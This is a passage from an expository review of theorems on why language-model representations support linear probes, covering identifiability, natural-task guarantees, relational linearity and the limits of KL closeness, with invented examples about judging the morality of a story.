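log p(c | x, y) − log p(c | x, y₀) = log [p(y | c)/p(y₀ | c)] − log [p(y | x)/p(y₀ | x)].

If the left side is close to zero for every c and every text, then the relative probability of the two tokens barely depends on the cause or the text. In the limit, the hidden causes no longer affect the choice between the tokens that the proof uses to reconstruct f(x). A model could compensate with large representations and tiny unembedding differences, but then the inverse of Lᵀ would magnify the remainder too. The conditions make the error small in absolute terms, but a useful theorem would need it to be small compared with the signal.

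Liu and colleagues also state that the formula is exact when ε = 0, meaning that the text and the next token fully determine the causes. They argue that the posterior then puts all its weight on one combination c*, so log p(c* | x, y) = log 1 = 0 and the h terms cancel. But h averages over p(c | y), which usually gives weight to other combinations too, and for those the logarithm is log 0, or minus infinity. In the approval example, if the text proves that the speaker approves, h for the word "good" contains 0.4 × log 0, and the linear term also contains log 0. As p approaches 1, these two terms grow but offset each other, leaving the correct value of 0.41, whereas dropping one of them makes the result infinite.

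The step is valid if each token can come from only one combination of causes. In that case p(c | y) has all its weight on that combination, h is zero, and log p(y | x) equals log p(c | x) plus a constant. In the example, speakers who approve would always write "good" and the others never would. The formula is then exact, but the total-variation distance between tokens with different causes is 1, as far as possible from what the theorem's condition requires.

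A weaker result holds without any approximation. Under the diversity condition, a perfect model's f(x) depends on the text only through the posterior over hidden causes, because the posterior determines every next-token probability. With a single yes-or-no cause, the log-ratio between two words that reflect it either always rises or always falls as the posterior increases, so a linear probe can apply any cutoff on the posterior. With many causes, the others also affect the log-ratio, so a linear boundary is no longer guaranteed.

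### What the representation can lose

Even where the linear formula is accurate, A has far more columns than rows. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, while the representation in the smallest LLaMA-2 model has 4,096 dimensions, so A has a null space of at least 1,044,480 dimensions. Two texts whose log posteriors differ only by a vector in this space have the same representation. A linear probe with weights v computes v·f(x), which equals (Aᵀv)·λ(x) plus a constant. It can therefore measure only contrasts between combinations that are in the row space of A, which may or may not include the contrast between "sorry and honest" and "sorry and lying".

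In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that the representation has as many dimensions as there are combinations of concepts, and they concluded that A was invertible. The current version drops that claim, so it no longer guarantees that every posterior is recoverable.

The problem is smaller if the concepts are independent of each other once the text is known. The log posterior of a combination is then a sum of one term for each concept, so twenty yes-or-no concepts need 40 numbers instead of a million. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, restate the theorem in this form, assuming that the text leaves almost no uncertainty about the concepts. This assumption makes the joint posterior close to a product of separate posteriors by the usual measures, but those measures give little weight to improbable combinations, whose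 log probabilities are the largest entries in λ(x) in magnitude. For example, a narrator might be sorry and honest with probability 0.999, and gloating and lying with probability 0.001. The product of the separate posteriors would give "sorry and lying" a probability of about 0.001, while its true probability is zero, so the two logarithms are infinitely far apart.

*Concept Component Analysis* also describes a method for recovering each concept's log posterior without labels. The problem is ill-posed because many different sets of concepts and mixing matrices produce the same representations, and having more concepts than dimensions makes it worse. The method therefore favours solutions in which only a few concepts are active in any text. On models from the Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, its best variant found features whose correlation with the outputs of supervised probes was about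 0.70 to 0.80, compared with about 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders, a common way of splitting activations into a few active features. The probes stand in for the true posterior, which nobody can observe. Labelled examples of approval resolve the ambiguity by identifying its direction, but they can't restore a contrast that A has removed.

A concept can also be missing from the representation because it doesn't affect which words come next. Suppose two narrators differ only in whether they are sorry, and this doesn't change any next-token probability. The text so far may reveal which narrator is sorry, but a perfect model makes the same predictions for both, and under the diversity condition f(x) is also the same. A probe could still do better than chance if remorse were correlated with something that does affect the next words.

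The same concept can appear in the representation at one point in a text and not at another, because the relevant words are those that come next. Remorse has little bearing on whether "meat" follows "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired", but a great deal on what follows "When I heard he was sick, I felt". The theorem gives no reason for the last layer to represent remorse after the first phrase, even if remorse is central to the rest of the story. Earlier layers may well represent it, since the network can use their activations when it predicts later words, but Liu and colleagues don't analyze those layers.

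### Evidence from simulations and language models

Liu and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial data. They generated yes-or-no causes with random dependencies, scrambled them into binary observations, and trained a small neural network to predict one masked observation from the rest. Then they trained a linear classifier to recover the causes from the network's representation. With three causes, the classifier became more accurate as the network received more observations, as expected if more observations make the causes easier to determine. With four to eight causes, the classifier worked whether the dependencies among them were sparse or dense.

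These results support linear separability, but they can't confirm the log-posterior formula. Accuracy depends only on which side of a boundary each example falls on. In the approval example, accuracy would be perfect even where the linear term is more than double the true value. The same objection applies when Liu and colleagues use high probe accuracy on Pythia models as evidence that the remainder is small.

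They tested a consequence of the theory on real language models, using 27 concepts from an earlier collection of word pairs. The pairs included "actor" and "actress", "accept" and "accepted", "Austria" and "Vienna", and French words with their Spanish translations. For each concept, they computed a direction from the differences between the paired words' representations and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two sides of the pairs. Each classifier's weight vector should line up with its own concept's direction and not with the other 26. If all the vectors are scaled to the same length, the table of dot products between classifiers and directions should then look like an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and small values elsewhere.

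The directions roughly matched the classifiers in the Pythia, LLaMA-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The pattern persisted when Liu and colleagues computed the directions from half of the word pairs and trained the classifiers on the other half. They used classifiers trained on shuffled labels as a baseline for chance agreement. This is good evidence that the concepts have consistent directions, but weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, because the difference between two linearly separable groups will tend to agree with a classifier that separates them, regardless of why they are separable.

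Most of the 27 concepts concern grammar or translation. A further test on Pythia models used eight other sets of pairs, including positive and negative words ("good" and "bad"), words for truth and falsity ("authentic" and "fake"), and words for harmful and neutral things ("dangerous" and "harmless"). The results looked similar, though Liu and colleagues warn that such pairs are noisier. These pairs are the closest their experiments come to values, but they are only loosely related to them. Separating "good" from "bad" shows that a model represents a difference between two words, and the narrator of the dog story may use neither.

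Liu and colleagues also tried to check their conditions. They normalised the outputs of the 27 probes to sum to one and treated the result as a posterior over concepts. Total-variation distances from a reference concept ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. They estimated ε as 0.75, the value that only 5% of examples fell below. Multiplying each distance by |log 0.75| gave at most 0.09, and they concluded that the remainder is negligible.

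But the product is small only because ε is large. The theorem needs ε close to 0, and at 0.75 the most probable concept has only a quarter of the probability. The normalisation is also hard to interpret, because a word can be both plural and French, so the 27 concepts aren't mutually exclusive and their probabilities needn't sum to 1. These numbers don't show that language models meet the theorem's conditions.

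### When the training algorithm does part of the work

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) begins with a version of the case in which each token has only one possible set of causes. Its concepts are yes-or-no variables, and no two combinations produce the same token, so the token determines the value of every concept. The text before the token settles only some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so the model has to divide its probability between "king" and "queen".

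Their first theorem concerns the unembedding differences between tokens that differ in one concept, such as g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman). Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, the model's log-odds between the two tokens in a pair equal the overall log-odds of the two genders. Then all the differences have the same dot product with f(x) in those contexts, so they must be equal except for a part perpendicular to all of those representations. This explains why the directions from "queen" to "king" and from "woman" to "man" are nearly parallel. The assumption holds if all the concepts are independent, but this describes values poorly, since a narrator who poisons dogs, for example, is more likely than other narrators to gloat about it.

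Jiang and colleagues accept that this assumption is strict, and their main contribution does without it. When the text settles a concept, tokens with the wrong value should have a probability of zero, which softmax can approach only by pushing scores further and further apart. Training never reaches a final answer, and what settles down is the direction of the vectors. To study this, Jiang and colleagues isolate a piece of the training problem. Let f₁ and f₀ be the representations of a context in which the concept is present and one in which it is absent, and let Δ_c be the unembedding difference for the pair of tokens labelled c. The loss is

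Σ_c [exp(−Δ_c·f₁) + exp(Δ_c·f₀)].

Each Δ_c needs a positive dot product with f₁ and a negative one with f₀. Many directions achieve this, and along any of them the loss falls to zero as the vector gets longer. But an earlier result in optimisation theory shows that gradient descent on a loss of this kind converges to the direction that separates the two cases by the widest margin. That direction depends only on f₁ and f₀, so the differences for all pairs become parallel. If f₁ and f₀ also change during training, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, f₁ − f₀ ends up pointing in the same direction too.

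Researchers call a training algorithm's tendency to pick one solution among many its implicit bias. This bias could explain why experimenters often find that language models represent unrelated concepts as directions that are close to perpendicular, even though the models' predictions don't determine the angles between them. Jiang and colleagues show that this happens in their model if training has aligned the representations with the unembeddings.

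In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between difference vectors for the same concept was at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. In LLaMA-2, the direction from French sentences to their Spanish translations lined up better with the matching direction for single words than with unrelated directions, though the similarities were lower than in the simulations. The theorem about gradient descent covers only the isolated piece of training, but the simulations suggest that the effect extends beyond it. The assumption that each token reveals every concept is harder to accept for values, because a word like "meat" doesn't reveal remorse, even if "sorry" might.

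### Recovering concepts from varied data or related pairs

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, aim to recover only the concepts of interest, not every hidden cause. A researcher who cares about remorse, hostility and honesty in a story, for example, doesn't need to recover the weather. In the paper's setup, a function maps a vector Z of continuous hidden variables to an observation. The function can be highly nonlinear, but it never maps two vectors to the same observation. A basic concept is a direction a in the hidden space, and its value for an observation is the dot product a·Z.

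The extra information comes from environments, which are datasets selected for particular values of some of the concepts. One might contain mostly posts with a certain level of remorse, and another mostly posts with certain levels of hostility and honesty. The selection is noisy, and the theorem assumes that the noise is normally distributed. For n basic concepts, n + 2 datasets are typically enough, including one without any selection, so five would typically be enough for the three traits above. Earlier methods that recover all of Z need roughly as many datasets as Z has dimensions, which could be a thousand. The datasets must vary enough, and for any two concepts, some dataset must select on the first without selecting on the second.

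The proof compares each selected dataset with the unselected one. Because the noise is normally distributed, the log-ratio of their densities is a quadratic function of the concept values. Any two models that fit all the datasets must have the same log-ratios. Differentiating these gives linear equations, which imply that the two models' concepts are also the same up to order, scale and a constant shift. In simulations with two to four concepts, the method recovered the concept values with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.94 to 0.99.

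This theorem doesn't explain why a language model would represent concepts linearly, because it defines a concept as something linear in the hidden space. For language models, Rajendran and colleagues assume that pretraining has already produced a linear representation of truth, citing earlier experiments. They argue that the training data are diverse enough to serve as the environments, but a web corpus isn't sorted by how remorseful its narrators are, and they don't check whether it meets the theorem's conditions.

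If we assume linearity, the theory does help explain a steering method. The method averages the differences between the representations of true and false answers to the same questions, over many such pairs. Differences unrelated to truth should cancel out, leaving a vector along the truth direction. Rajendran and colleagues refined this by giving more weight to pairs that resembled the question at hand. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, LLaMA's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 25.7% without steering to 28.8% with the ordinary average and 29.5% with the weighted one. The weighted version also disturbed the model's other predictions more than the ordinary average did.

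Contrastive learning has a stronger recovery theorem. It trains a network to give similar representations to related observations, such as two crops of one photograph, and different representations to unrelated ones. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves that such a network can recover the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. This preserves angles and relative distances between the hidden variables, which is more than next-token prediction guarantees.

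Their hidden vectors z are spread evenly over a sphere. The partner of z in a related pair is a vector z̃ with probability density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), so nearby partners are more likely, and a larger κ keeps them closer. As in the work of Rajendran and colleagues, different hidden vectors must produce different observations. With unlimited unrelated examples for comparison, the training loss measures how well the network's dot products reproduce this density. The best network matches it exactly, so its representations have the same dot products as the hidden vectors, apart from a constant factor. The representations must therefore match the hidden vectors up to rotation, reflection and rescaling, because no other transformations of a sphere preserve dot products up to a constant factor.

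In simulations with ten hidden variables, a linear map from the learned representation explained 99.4% of their variance when the assumptions held and between 98% and 99.9% in several cases where they didn't. A linear map from the raw observations explained only about 62% to 68%. Recovery failed when the hidden vectors clustered more tightly than the related pairs did, because related and unrelated observations then looked alike.

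That robustness doesn't extend to the assumption that each observation has only one possible hidden vector, which the generators in these simulations always satisfied. The assumption is reasonable for a clear picture of a single object, which determines the object's position and colour. But the sentence about the dog fits a narrator who is sorry, one who is gloating and one who never looked at the label. No function of the sentence can determine which of them wrote it, so a representation of the sentence could at most contain the probability of each.

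## When a linear classifier can answer a question of value

Many questions about values can be answered without recovering the hidden causes of a text, which is hard. Each example in the ETHICS task pairs a sentence with the label most annotators agreed on. For a task like this, a theorem only has to connect the label with something the model computes, such as its next-word probabilities.

### Judgment as sentence completion

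Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) argue in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* that anyone who knew the true probability of every next word could sort good film reviews from bad ones by checking whether ":)" or ":(" was more likely to follow. Most reviews continue with an ordinary word like "The", so it helps to add the prompt "This movie is" and compare the probabilities of words such as "good" and "boring". This procedure is a linear classifier on next-word probabilities. It gives words of praise positive weights, words of complaint negative weights and all other words zero weight, then classifies the review by the sign of the weighted sum.

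Their definition of a natural task generalises the procedure. Let p*(y | x) be the true probability that the word y follows the text x, and let the label be +1 or −1. A classifier gives each word a weight v(y), and the score of a text is

Σ_y v(y) p*(y | x).

The hinge loss on a text is 1 − label × score, or zero if that is negative. It is at least 1 whenever the score has the wrong sign, so the average loss is an upper limit on the error rate. A task is (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights, none larger than B in absolute value, gives an average loss of at most τ. Without the limit B, a classifier could rely on differences in probability too small for any trained model to reproduce.

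### The guarantee and its proof

A real model's probabilities p(y | x) are only approximate. Its training loss, the cross-entropy, is the average of −log p(y | x) over the words people wrote. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, and ε now stands for the gap between the model's loss and that minimum. γ is the largest number for which every text in the task is at least γ times as common in the training distribution as in the task. If film reviews made up a thousandth of the training text and were otherwise typical, γ would be 0.001.

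The theorem is that for a (τ, B)-natural task, some linear classifier on the model's own probabilities has a loss of at most

τ + B√(2ε/γ).

The proof applies the weights that work for the true probabilities to the model's probabilities. The hinge loss can't change by more than the score does, so the extra loss is at most the average absolute change in the score. That average is at most the square root of the average squared change.

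Next, the proof bounds the average squared change over the task by 1/γ times the average over all training text. This bound holds because every task text is at least γ times as common in the training distribution as in the task.

The last step bounds how much the score changes for a single text. No weight exceeds B, so the change is at most B times the sum of |p(y | x) − p*(y | x)| over all words y. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's distribution from the true one. D equals the model's excess cross-entropy on that text, and its average over the training text is ε. The average squared change is therefore at most 2B²ε, and combining this with the earlier steps gives the bound.

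The guarantee requires a very small ε. With B = 3.3 and γ = 1, ε must be at most about 0.00045 to keep the extra loss below 0.1. With γ = 0.001, it must be a thousand times smaller. The factor 1/γ covers the unlikely case in which the model makes all its errors on the task's texts. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version with a coefficient that depends on how the model's errors are distributed. This coefficient is close to 1 if the errors are similar across all kinds of text.

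### Is this act wrong?

To see which tasks are natural, Saunshi and colleagues divide the vocabulary in two. An indicative word settles the label's probabilities by itself: once somebody has written "cruel" after "That was", the story adds nothing. An irrelevant word, such as "a" or "very", adds nothing to what the story already reveals. If the indicative words have the same total probability α after every story, then

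P(wrong | x) = Σ P(wrong | y) p*(y | x) + (1 − α) P(wrong | x),

where the sum covers the indicative words. Moving the last term to the left and dividing by α makes P(wrong | x) a weighted sum of next-word probabilities. The difference between the probabilities of the two labels is then a score with weights no larger than 1/α. Its average hinge loss is at most four times the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. So the task is natural with B = 1/α and τ at most four times the Bayes error. The argument is informal, and real words only roughly fall into the two groups.

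The example below uses invented numbers to apply this to acts that a narrator describes. Each text ends with the prompt "That was". Condemning words such as "cruel" and "wrong" have a weight of 1/0.3, and approving words such as "kind" and "fine" have a weight of −1/0.3, so a positive score means "wrong".

| Text before "That was" | Condemning words | Approving words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat. | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
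| I fed my neighbor's dog the fresh meat. | 0.03 | 0.27 | −0.8 |
| I fed the dog expired meat again, because I'm such a good neighbor. | 0.09 | 0.21 | −0.4 |
| I read my teenage son's messages without asking. | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| I added two minutes to my timesheet. | 0.0027 | 0.0003 | 0.008 |

The first two texts are the favourable case. People often write a verdict after such stories, and the verdict matches the label.

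The third text is ironic, so the narrator is likely to continue in the same tone, and "kind" no longer indicates a kind act. If people were only ironic about bad acts, a classifier could correct for this by giving a large positive weight to words that accompany irony, such as "lol". But people are also ironic about harmless acts, and write "I'm a monster" after taking the last slice of cake. If both kinds of irony are common, a condemning word means "wrong" in a sincere text and "fine" in an ironic one. This is the same XOR structure as the household's rule about meat, so a linear rule on the probabilities may fail even though any reader would recognize the irony.

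The fourth act is contested. If annotators split 60 to 40 on every act in a task, even the best classifier has an error rate of 40%, and the limit on τ is 1.6. That limit is useless, because a classifier that gives every text a score of zero has a loss of only 1. ETHICS largely avoids the problem by leaving out scenarios that divided its annotators. A good result on ETHICS therefore gives little reason to expect a good result on moral questions that people argue about.

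In the last row the score has the right sign, but people rarely pass judgment on two minutes, so the sentence is more likely to continue with "yesterday". If a whole task were like this, α would be 0.003 and B would be 333. To get the same guarantee as in the first row, the model would need an ε ten thousand times smaller. Moral judgments that everyone shares without writing them down may be the hardest kind to guarantee from text prediction.

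The prompt also determines whose judgment the classifier measures. After "That was", the next word is the narrator's verdict, and narrators tend to excuse themselves. "Most people would say that was" elicits public opinion, and "Looking back, I feel" elicits the narrator's own feelings. But a prompt that people rarely write makes γ small, and if some prompted text never occurs in the training distribution, the guarantee no longer holds.

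### From word probabilities to the representation

So far the classifier has used the next-word probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A linear probe instead uses f(x), a much shorter vector. If a single pair of words decides the task, such as "wrong" and "fine", moving to f(x) takes no further assumptions, because the log-ratio of the two probabilities is already linear in f(x). The theory needs more assumptions if the verdict is spread over dozens of words, because a sum of their probabilities isn't linear in f(x).

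Saunshi and colleagues go by way of the average unembedding under the model's prediction:

m(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) g(y).

The same √ε bound holds for linear classifiers on m(x), provided that each word's weight is linear in its unembedding, so that v(y) = u·g(y) for some vector u. The score is then u·m(x). This version helps when a model's representations are too small to express the true distribution. When f(x) is the best vector for fixed unembeddings, the gradient of the loss is zero, so m(x) equals the average unembedding under the true probabilities. Such a model can get individual probabilities wrong and still get m(x) exactly right, so here ε only has to measure the gap from the best model with the same unembeddings.

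To extend the result to f(x), they assume that the logarithm of the softmax denominator is a quadratic function of f(x). Its gradient is m(x), and the gradient of a quadratic function is linear, so m(x) = Kf(x) + k for some matrix K and vector k. Any linear classifier on m(x) is then also a linear classifier on f(x). The assumption would hold approximately if the unembeddings were distributed like draws from a normal distribution. In GPT-2, the best linear fit left between 18% and 39% of the squared length of m(x) unexplained, depending on the texts, so the theorem only loosely supports using a linear classifier on f(x).

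f(x) performed better in the experiments than the theory suggested. On two-way sentiment classification with a small GPT-2 model, a linear classifier was right 87.5% of the time using f(x) and 83.3% using m(x). Accuracy was 82.6% with the probabilities of about 30 relevant words, 78.7% with those of one or two words per class, and 67.5% with a random projection of all the probabilities to 768 numbers, the same length as f(x). Adding a prompt raised all of these scores. The results are good evidence that sentiment classification is close to a natural task, but Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain why f(x) beats m(x). None of the tasks was a moral one.

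Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, obtains a result for the contextual representation f(x) itself, without the quadratic assumption. The argument requires that words favouring the same class have similar unembeddings. For example, if "cruel" and "heartless" have nearly the same unembedding g, their combined probability is roughly proportional to exp(f(x)·g), and its logarithm is roughly linear in f(x). The softmax denominator is the same for both classes, so it drops out of the comparison. Wang also shows that such words should have similar unembeddings because, when prediction is accurate, the distance between two words' unembeddings reflects how different their contexts are, as long as both words are reasonably common.

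The resulting bound concerns the probe's excess error, meaning how much more often it errs than the best possible classifier. It adds up four terms:

- the model's prediction error;
- an error from treating each class's words as a single direction;
- a mismatch between the evidence in the words and the actual labels;
- the cost of fitting the probe to a limited number of labelled examples.

The bound raises their sum to a power between one half and one, and the power is higher when near-ties between classes are rarer. The square root in the earlier guarantee is the slowest of these rates.

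For moral judgment, the second term is a concern. "Illegal", "rude" and "disgusting" can all condemn an act, but people use them in different contexts, so a model that predicts accurately should keep their unembeddings apart. Wang's bound on the spread of a class's unembeddings also approaches zero only if each word almost always goes with a single class, and ironic use makes that less likely. The theorem is about classifying a missing word from its context, such as whether a gap holds a place name or a person's name, not a whole text. It could cover predicting whether the word after "That was" will condemn something, but applying it to whether the act in a story is wrong would take further argument. Wang illustrates the theory with a simulated language of 48 tokens, where the probe's excess error fell as the number of labelled examples grew.

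### Guarantees from the structure of the data

Two older results assume more about how texts and labels relate and less about which words people write. In *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, Lee, Lei and colleagues (2020) split each observation into two parts and train a network to predict the second from the first. On a forum, the parts could be a story and a comment below it, with the comment coded as a vector. Their result assumes that the parts are independent given the label. If the label is whether the act in the story was wrong, then once it is known, the story's other details don't help predict the comment.

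Let a be the average comment vector for wrong acts and b the average for other acts. The best prediction of the comment, under squared error, is

ψ(x) = P(wrong | x) a + (1 − P(wrong | x)) b.

P(wrong | x) is the dot product of ψ(x) − b with a − b, divided by the squared length of a − b. The probability is therefore an affine function of ψ(x), which the network learned, even if it depends on the words of the story in a complicated way. The number of labelled examples needed grows with the number of classes, not with the size of the input. The result requires a and b to differ, so it also fails if comments don't depend on whether the act was wrong.

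If the second part is the next word, coded as a list with a single 1, then ψ(x) is the list of next-word probabilities, and the result becomes a special case of a natural task. But conditional independence is implausible here, since a comment about the dog will mention the dog whatever the label. Lee and colleagues say the assumption rarely holds in practice. Their main theorem relaxes it by adding other hidden variables, such as topic, and allowing an error that grows with the remaining dependence.

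HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, drop the independence assumption for contrastive learning. They picture a graph whose points are altered versions of images, such as crops and recoloured copies, with a link between any two that could come from the same original. Two very different French bulldogs can be connected through a chain of intermediate bulldogs, while links between dogs and cats are rare. Their training loss,

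−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

rewards similar representations for a linked pair x and x⁺ and penalises similarity between independently drawn x and x⁻. Minimising it recovers, up to a linear map, the leading eigenvectors of the graph, which separate its clusters. If the representation has more dimensions than the graph has clusters and few links cross between classes, a linear classifier makes few errors.

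HaoChen and colleagues tested this on images, and moral labels would fit it badly. If the alterations delete a random word, "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" and "I fed my neighbor's dog the fresh meat" can both become "I fed my neighbor's dog the meat", which links a wrong act to a harmless one. Many of the paired scenarios in ETHICS would produce links like this. Alterations that preserved the moral point would avoid the problem, but choosing them would require already knowing it.

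### Answering before anyone asks

A model can compute a judgment in response to a prompt, and the guarantees about sentence completion apply to the representation after the prompt. A probe on the story alone works only if the story's representation already contains the judgment, and *All or None* gives a condition under which it does.

Let x be a story, q a question such as "Would most people call this wrong?", and xq the two joined together. The model has relational linearity for q if there are a matrix A_q and a vector a_q such that

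f(xq) = A_q f(x) + a_q for every text x.

The full definition requires this only within a chosen subspace, which should contain the differences between the unembeddings of the relevant answers. The same matrix and vector must work for all texts, so that asking the question applies the same affine map to every story.

A linear probe follows in one line. The log-ratio between "yes" and "no" after the question is f(xq)·(g(yes) − g(no)), and substituting the definition gives

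log [p(yes | xq)/p(no | xq)] = w·f(x) + b,

with w = A_qᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)) and b = a_q·(g(yes) − g(no)). The probe reads from the story alone exactly how confident the model would be if somebody asked. For questions with more than two possible answers, a weight vector for each answer does the same job.

The "all or none" theorem then applies the equivalence of models with equal predictions. Under the diversity condition, two such models satisfy f(x) = T f′(x) for one invertible matrix T and every text, including texts that end with the question. If the first model has relational linearity, then T f′(xq) = A_q T f′(x) + a_q, and multiplying by the inverse of T gives

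f′(xq) = T⁻¹A_q T f′(x) + T⁻¹a_q.

This is again an affine map, so the second model has the property too. The same argument works in the other direction, so either all the equivalent models have the property or none do. Without diversity, the theorem also requires that the chosen subspace, and the directions of f(x) that the map uses, lie in the parts of the two spaces that affect predictions.

Relational linearity is a premise here, and nothing above shows that any model has it for any question. *All or None* leaves open whether and why linear properties emerge. Even a capable model can violate the premise. In the example of the household's rule, suppose f(x) for a complete story consists of two numbers, one for whether the meat is expired and one for whether it goes in the bin. When the model then reads the question, it runs its layers again over the new words, with access to its activations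 for the whole story, and can easily compute the XOR. It answers correctly every time, although no linear probe on f(x) can.

The representation f(x) can also lack the answer, because the last layer need not keep details that don't affect the next word. The model could still answer a question about the story, since it can use its activations for the earlier words. Relational linearity "for every text" is therefore too much to expect, and the practical question is how closely it holds for the kinds of complete sentences that researchers probe.

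### A test on two language models

Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* with four questions about a sentence: its language, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. They used between 8,090 and 10,000 sentences for each question. They tested only the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, so the results don't cover base models.

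For each sentence they recorded the model's activations for the sentence alone, and then the probabilities it gave to the possible answers when asked. On 80% of the sentences they fitted a linear probe that turned the first into the second, and on the rest they measured how far the probe's probabilities were from the model's. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The procedure needs no human labels, since the probe's target is the model's own answer. As a control, they fitted the same probe to activations shuffled among the sentences. These are the divergences at the middle layer of each model:

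| Question | Llama | Llama, shuffled | Gemma | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 1.70 |
| Truth | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Language | 0.06 | 2.04 | 2.19 | 6.16 |

Relational linearity is a very good approximation for Llama on these three questions, but a much rougher one for Gemma. Gemma tends to give answers with near certainty, which makes its probabilities harder to match. It does better on a looser test, in which the probe only has to pick the model's most likely answer about truth. The probe's agreement with the model on this test, measured by F1 score (maximum 1), is 0.94 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma. A researcher could therefore use either model to get a yes or no, but only Llama is reliable for estimating how confident the model would be.

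The question about facts and opinions shows two ways to misread such results. First, a high probe score does not mean the model answers correctly, because relational linearity concerns what the model would answer, right or wrong. Llama did slightly worse on this question than always choosing the more common label would, yet the probe matched its answers with a score of 0.88. Second, a probe can reproduce a constant answer by ignoring the sentence. Valer and colleagues calculated a score for this kind of collapse, from 0 to 1, and Gemma, which gave almost the same answer to every sentence, scored 0.91. A probe could match a model that always replies "it depends" to a moral question in the same way.

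Wording also affected the results, though unevenly. Changing the answers to the truth question from True/False to Valid/Invalid or Yes/No barely changed Llama's results, while Gemma's varied substantially in the early layers and less in the middle ones. Asking the language question in Italian lowered the agreement from 0.98 to 0.90 for Llama and from 0.62 to 0.51 for Gemma. Each phrasing is formally a different q with its own matrix, so the definition allows the results to differ. But a probe that depends on the phrasing measures something narrower than what the model represents about the sentence.

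The experiment also departs from the definition, which adds a question at the end. Valer and colleagues instead placed the instructions before the sentence and a cue such as "Truthfulness:" after it, and they warn that the original version might not hold. The match was usually worse in the last layer, the only one the theorem covers, than in the middle layers.

None of the four questions was about values, but the same method would apply to questions that are. A researcher could give a base model stories like the one about the dog and fit separate probes for "Would most people call this wrong?" and "Does the narrator regret it?" Success on one question wouldn't imply success on the other. A probe for "Would you do this?" would predict only the reply of whichever speaker the model was imitating.

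## What imperfect training does to the guarantees

The proof that models with the same predictions share their representations up to a linear map requires the predictions to match exactly, and real models only come close. If we measure closeness by the quantity that training minimises, nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly linearly related representations. A probe for condemnation in one model may therefore not have a counterpart in the other that works nearly as well.

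### Nearly equal predictions

Training minimises the average KL divergence of a model's predictions from the true probabilities, up to a constant. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to converting one model's representations into the other's.

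This small invented example follows their construction. The vocabulary is "wrong", "cruel", "fine" and "kind", and M = 2. Each of the four texts has a different most likely next word. The table gives each text's representation, and the unembedding of its most likely word is the same vector multiplied by a number ρ.

| Most likely next word | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
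| cruel | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| fine | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| kind | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In the first model, the two coordinates add up to 1 for the condemning texts and −1 for the approving texts, so a linear probe detects condemnation perfectly. No linear probe can do this in the second model, because the condemning texts lie at two opposite corners of a square and the approving texts at the other two, the same XOR arrangement as in the household's rule about meat.

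The models' scores differ only for words to which both models give low probability. After the first text, both give "wrong" a score of ρ and "kind" a score of 0. The first model gives "cruel" a score of 0 and "fine" a score of −ρ, and the second model swaps these two scores. The other three texts follow the same pattern. As ρ grows, the scores differ more, but the probabilities of the words they differ on shrink towards zero. KL divergence weights each difference by the word's probability, so the divergence shrinks too.

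| ρ | Probability of the most likely word | KL divergence | Sum of squared score differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.129 | 18 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.015 | 72 |
| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.00007 | 288 |

The representations are the same in every row. Nielsen and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a pair of models of this kind. As they lengthened the unembeddings from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations, which is 1 for an exact linear relation, never rose above 0.001.

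The second model's predictions still contain the information about condemnation. The probabilities of "wrong" and "cruel" add up to nearly 1 after the condemning texts and nearly 0 after the others, so a linear classifier on next-word probabilities, of the kind Saunshi and colleagues studied, works for both models, and only the probe on f(x) fails. A small training loss therefore supports the guarantees about sentence completion much better than it supports the transfer of probes between models.

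Ordinary writing is less predictable than these four texts, and when several words are plausible, a small KL divergence forces two models to agree on the ratios between those words' probabilities. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible, which leaves thousands of other tokens' scores almost unconstrained. Different texts make different words plausible, so together they might determine the whole representation, but the theorem shows that this isn't guaranteed.

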